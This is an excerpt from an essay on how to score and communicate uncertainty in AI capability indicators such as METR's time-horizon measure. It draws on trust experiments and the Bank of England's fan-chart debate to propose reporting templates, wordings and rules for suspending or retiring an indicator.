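| Both, pooled | 4.8 hours | 1.4 to 16 hours |

The pooled range contains 12 hours. Averaging the ends of the two ranges on a log scale would give a narrower range, 1.8 to 12.5 hours, because it ignores how much the two forecasts disagree. But the choice of four months benefits from hindsight, and a pool can only cover possibilities someone thought to include.

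Equal weights are a better starting point than weights based on how well each shape predicted held-out data. With a series as short as METR's, the shapes' scores on held-out data hardly differ, so weights based on them would mostly reflect chance. Changing the equal weights is justified only when a shape has clearly failed on later data.

### Scoring past forecasts

Anyone can make a range that contains the outcome by making it wide enough, so a score has to reward narrow ranges as well as correct ones. A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. Nguyen and Fithian used such rules to compare time-horizon curves. For a 95% range, one proper rule is the interval score, where lower is better:

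score = width of the range + 40 × distance by which the outcome missed it

The 40 is 2 divided by 0.05, the share of outcomes that should fall outside the range. The score for time horizons, like the size of a revision, should be in doublings. In the backtest, the random-walk range with noise of 0.5 was 2.8 doublings wide and missed the outcome by 0.58, so it scores 2.8 + 40 × 0.58 = 26. The interval for the doubling time alone scores 58. The ranges with noise of 0.8 and 1.3 score 4.4 and 7.2, and the pooled range scores 3.5. A range as wide as the one from METR's early chart would score 13 if it contained the outcome.

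One backtest can't show that a method is reliable. If the first three years of a six-year series are used to estimate the growth rate, only three one-year forecasts that don't overlap can be tested. A range that contains 80% of outcomes would contain all three about half the time, so it would often look like a 95% range. Farmer and Lafond divided each error by its expected size so that they could pool results from all 53 technologies, and they simulated artificial data to allow for overlapping forecasts. Publishers of AI indicators could also pool errors, but many of the same AI models appear in several of their series, so the pooled errors would provide less evidence than the number of series suggests.

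Each backtest should also use the version of the data that existed on the forecast date. METR's later task suite lowered the estimates for GPT-4, which steepened the trend. Using the revised estimates to backtest a forecast from February 2025 would rely on information that nobody had at the time.

Forecasts published in advance avoid this problem. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. In March, after METR had measured Opus 4.6 in February, Cotra called that forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. Compared with the 40-hour working week in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, the January median was too low by a factor of 1.7, and the March guess was too high by a factor of at least 2.5.

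That comparison is provisional, because the year has a few weeks left and METR has changed its tasks since January. The forecast did not specify how to handle such a change. A forecaster can specify in advance the indicator, the success rate, the publication date that counts and what to do after a series break.

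## Reporting uncertainty to readers

Most people see an indicator as one number in a headline. A publisher can't control how others quote the number, but it can decide what appears next to it in the release. This template is filled in for Claude Opus 4.6, using METR's figures as of October 2026:

| Part of the release | Entry for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Estimate | About 12 hours, at a 50% success rate |
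| Interval | 5 to 61 hours (95%) |
| What the interval leaves out | Errors in the human times, other ways of fitting the curve (which gave roughly 8 to 12 hours), and all work outside METR's kind of task |
| Vintage | Data file of October 2026, which includes the correction of 3 March |
| Break | Version 1.1 of the task suite, not comparable with version 1.0 or with the longer tasks of November 2026 |
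| What readers may conclude | The best models of early 2026 could do much longer software tasks than those of early 2025 |
| What readers may not conclude | That the model can work alone for 12 hours, or do a programmer's job |

The data best support conclusions about growth, so those are the ones readers may draw. In METR's January 2026 note, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors had no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, but stood by the long-run growth rate.

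The row on what the interval leaves out is there to keep readers from treating a 95% interval as the whole uncertainty. The economist Charles Manski has long criticized statistical agencies for publishing single figures with no measure of error, since users then treat the figure as exact or guess how wrong it is. He also distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty that a sampling interval misses. Some disappears as late data arrive, such as the uncertainty in a new AI model's first index values. Some is permanent, such as uncertainty about the answers of firms that never reply to the Census Bureau. The rest is conceptual, such as uncertainty about what a three-year time horizon would mean.

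### Drawing intervals and breaks

Where a chart leaves a gap at a series break, a label should describe the change. The data file should include the same description in a separate column, because people who download the data won't have the chart's labels.

In April 2026 critics pointed out that METR's chart cut off the top of the interval for Opus 4.6. This hid the side where the estimate was most uncertain. If an interval doesn't fit on a chart, the publisher can end it with an arrow and print the upper bound beside it.

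Two models can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, though readers tend to treat them as tied. A METR researcher replied to the critics that differences between models are generally significant, because most of the uncertainty comes from the task suite, which all the models share. Suppose one model has an estimated horizon of 4 hours and another 8, each with an error of a factor of two either way, so their intervals of 2 to 8 hours and 4 to 16 hours overlap. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.75, the interval for the ratio of the second horizon to the first is 1.2 to 3.3. If the errors were independent, it would be 0.75 to 5.3, and either model could have the longer horizon. A release that compares two models should therefore give an interval for the ratio of their horizons.

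### Does a range reduce trust?

Publishers often leave out uncertainty for fear of losing the public's trust. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether this fear is justified in five experiments with 5,780 people in total.

In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range ("minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000"), and a third group saw a sentence saying that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. These are the average ratings, with trust on a scale from 1 to 7:

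| | Figure alone | Figure and range | Figure and sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The sentence lowered trust in the number by a full point, while the small drop with the range was not statistically significant. Across the four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had no detectable effect on trust in the source. The sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21.

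The fourth experiment used a national sample of about 1,050 people and a more divisive subject, migration from the European Union. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less to begin with, but a range affected them no differently from anyone else.

The last experiment ran on the BBC News website in October 2019, in an article reporting that unemployment had risen to 3.9%. Each of the 1,531 readers who took part saw "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%", or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Those who saw the range thought the figure was less certain, but they trusted the figure and the statisticians behind it as much as the other readers did. These readers had chosen to answer a survey, and they rated the statisticians highly whichever version they saw.

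*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught the disease needed hospital care, and one version of the text added "range between 10% and 34%". The range slightly lowered trust in the number and did not affect trust in its source. A sentence that mentioned uncertainty without quantifying it could lower both. A second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, found that ranges also had little effect on trust when the numbers were projections.

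Studies disagree about how showing uncertainty affects trust. Kerr and colleagues cite one in which people who saw a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists. An earlier review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, describes work in which ranges made 25–49% of people think a source honest and competent, and 8–20% think the opposite. In the experiments of van der Bles and colleagues, showing uncertainty never raised trust, so publishers should not expect it to.

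The format also affects trust. In the third experiment, which compared eight versions of a news item, trust in the number fell when people saw a range without a central figure, or a figure followed by "±". It did not fall significantly when the range appeared in brackets after the central figure. The word "estimated" had no effect on trust, but it also did not make people aware that the number was uncertain.

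The intervals for AI models are often much wider than the ranges in these studies. The interval first published for Opus 4.6, 6 to 98 hours, spans a factor of 16. The closest range in the studies is from the third experiment, where unemployment had fallen by 116,000 "(range between 17,000 and 215,000)". That range spans a factor of almost 13, and it did not measurably reduce trust. But in the second experiment, halving or doubling a range's width did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the number was. Readers may therefore not notice that one model's interval is far wider than another's unless the writer tells them, for example by adding that the estimate is too uncertain to rank the model.

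### The dispute over fan charts

A fan chart shows a forecast as a central line inside bands that widen into the future. The Bank of England used fan charts for years to show the risks around its forecasts. After inflation rose far above those forecasts, the Bank commissioned a review from Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, Bernanke (2024) recommended eliminating the charts because he thought they added little useful information to what the Bank could communicate more directly. City AM's *Bank of England commits to ‘once in a generation’ reform* notes that the bands had also become increasingly wide.

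Bernanke wanted the Bank to give less prominence to its central forecast, describe risks in words, and publish scenarios, which are forecasts that assume a particular event, such as a long rise in energy prices. The Bank of England (2024) responded the same day, promising to act on all 12 recommendations. It agreed that fan charts had not worked well with the public but left open whether scenarios could replace them.

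The Bank of England (2025) redesigned its report in November 2025, adding detailed scenarios to the central forecast. In April 2026, with war in the Middle East making energy prices hard to predict, it published three scenarios and no central forecast. The only recent precedent was in May 2020, at the start of the pandemic.

Alan Taylor, who helps set the Bank's interest rate, defended the old chart that June in *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026), arguing that "even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there". Removing the chart may make a forecast look more precise than it is, so an ordinary error then damages the Bank's credibility. Scenarios can't replace the chart because they don't come with probabilities. Taylor also repeats a warning from Charles Goodhart, a former member of the Bank's rate-setting committee, that people shown an odd number of scenarios may mistake the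 middle one for the forecast.

In *Anchors aweigh?*, a paper with one author at the Bank, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026) showed inflation forecasts in six formats to 300 members of the public and 75 experts. About half of the public group could read the probability of a given outcome from a fan chart. Almost none could do so from a single line, which contains no probabilities, but half thought the line showed little uncertainty.

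The second part followed 1,600 people through a forecast, an error and a new forecast. It measured how far their own expectations were from the central bank's:

| Stage | Effect of a fan chart, compared with a single line |
|---|---|
| After the first forecast | 0.03 points further away |
| After an error of any kind | No significant difference (0.01 points closer) |
| After a large upward error, away from the bank's later forecast | 0.25 points closer |
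| After the new forecast | No significant difference |

McMahon and colleagues describe the fan chart as insurance against damage to a forecaster's reputation. The table supports this only for the worst errors. Averaged over all errors in the experiment, the benefit was smaller than the initial harm, so the case for fan charts depends on believing that large, unlucky errors do the most damage. The experiment did not test scenarios, which the Bank now uses instead, so it can't show whether they work better or worse.

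A fan chart also has to be accurate, meaning that about 90% of outcomes should fall inside its 90% band. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) found that the Bank's inflation bands did fairly well by this standard and its growth bands less well. Millard (2026), of Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research, concludes that bands based on past forecast errors remain useful, but that there is no convincing way to decide how lopsided to make them.

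AI publishers need fan charts to show ordinary forecast errors and scenarios to show disagreement about causes, such as whether AI will speed up AI research. If a publisher draws three scenario lines for METR's time horizon, each needs a probability, or readers will probably take the middle one as the forecast. The publisher can then show one band that combines all three. METR's record of forecasts is too short to check such a band, and the publisher should state this in the release.

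### Rewriting "14.5 hours"

In February 2026 METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with an interval of 6 to 98 hours. Each step here fixes one problem with quoting only "14.5 hours":

| Problem | Rewritten sentence |
|---|---|
| The hours seem to be the model's own | Claude Opus 4.6 can complete about half of the tasks that take a person 14.5 hours. |
| "Tasks" could mean any work | METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 can complete about half of self-contained software tasks that take a skilled person 14.5 hours. |
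| The decimal suggests precision | … that take a skilled person about 15 hours (range 6 to 98 hours). |
| The figure is out of date | … that take a skilled person about 12 hours (range 5 to 61 hours). |
| Long stretches of hours are hard to picture | … that take a skilled person about a day and a half (range five hours to a week and a half). |

The last row assumes an eight-hour day and a 40-hour week. A minister could therefore say:

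> METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 can complete about half of self-contained software tasks that take a skilled person about a day and a half (range five hours to a week and a half).

When the range is in the same sentence as the estimate, anyone who quotes the sentence also quotes the range. The 95% level and the list of what the interval leaves out can stay in the full release. If a minister is asked whether the model could replace programmers, the answer is that the tests behind the estimate can't show this, because real jobs involve other people, unclear goals and knowledge of a particular project.

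### Saying "at least"

METR's "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview meant that the estimate was beyond the range of the test, but many readers would think that the data ruled out anything lower. Two sentences keep these meanings apart:

> The estimated horizon is above 16 hours, the longest these tests can measure reliably. A horizon below 8.5 hours is unlikely, because it would produce a result this high less than 3% of the time.

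The 3% is the lower end of METR's 95% interval, which leaves out 2.5% on each side, so it is a 97.5% lower bound. A publisher that wants a 95% lower bound should use the lower end of a 90% interval, which would be somewhat higher.

A chart should show this model as an arrow pointing up from 16 hours, not a dot, and the data file should mark the 16 as a lower bound. Otherwise, three successive models at "at least 16 hours" will look as if progress had stopped to anyone who fits a trend to the file.

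### When to label, suspend or retire an indicator

A publisher can set the rules for an indicator's status before it knows which results they will affect. These are reasonable ones:

| Status | When it applies | What to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | The method is new, and nobody knows how much its values will be revised | All values, with "experimental" in the chart's title |
| Suspended | The test can't measure the models that the indicator is meant to follow | Lower bounds for those models, the old values unchanged, and a date for the next decision |
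| Retired | No affordable repair would make the number useful again | The last value, the reason, the full archive, and an overlap with any successor |

METR's figures from November 2026 belong in the first row because the tasks are new and much longer. An experimental label should have an end date so that it doesn't become a permanent excuse. The label could end after the first planned revision, when users can see how much the values changed.

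On 8 May 2026, METR put a notice on the chart, where readers would see it, saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. This in effect suspended part of the series and left the earlier values in place. But METR had already written in February that the suite was nearly saturated, and a rule fixed in advance would have warned readers earlier. For example, METR could stop giving point estimates once the best model solves more than half of the longest tasks, at which point the horizon becomes an extrapolation.

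In April 2026 a METR researcher wrote publicly that at some point it would not be worth maintaining the time horizon in its original form. The researcher expected the cost of writing long tasks and timing people on them to grow exponentially while the results became less meaningful. Most tasks that take people over 16 hours are not fully self-contained, and AI's effects depend more on how much it speeds up people's work.

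Timing four people on each of 20 tasks takes 1,280 hours if the tasks are 16 hours long, and 12,800 hours, or more than six working years, if they are 160 hours long. If the length of the tasks that frontier models can complete doubles every four months, the hours needed to keep up grow 8-fold a year. New tasks can also become too easy before they are ready. Another METR researcher reported that models had partly saturated MirrorCode, a suite METR built with Epoch AI, while it was still in development.

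METR chose to extend the measure in November instead of retiring it. That was reasonable while readers still relied on it and some models still failed the tasks. The alternatives the first researcher listed include AI judges that estimate how hard a task is, and data from people's ordinary work. Many of these would not produce results in human hours, so a successor would probably need a new name and its own chart. METR would also need to run the old and new measures in parallel to link them.

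### Do readers ignore the caveats?

There is good evidence that people ignore many caveats. Metavert's reference page misdescribes the time horizon in its opening lines, although METR's own page explains it. In experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, people did not notice the word "estimated" and barely reacted to the width of a range. Journalists also shorten what they quote.

This is a reason to write fewer caveats and put the important one right beside the headline number. Readers of the BBC article noticed a range when it came straight after the figure. Analysts and organizations that republish the data still need the longer list to avoid mistakes that would spread to everyone who relies on their work. The publisher can also point to it when someone draws a conclusion that the data don't support.

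None of these experiments tested whether a range leads people to make better decisions, and none used AI indicators. A publisher can cheaply test its own wording by showing each of two versions of a sentence to 150 people and asking them all whether the model could work alone for 12 hours. The test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 16 percentage points in wrong answers between the groups.
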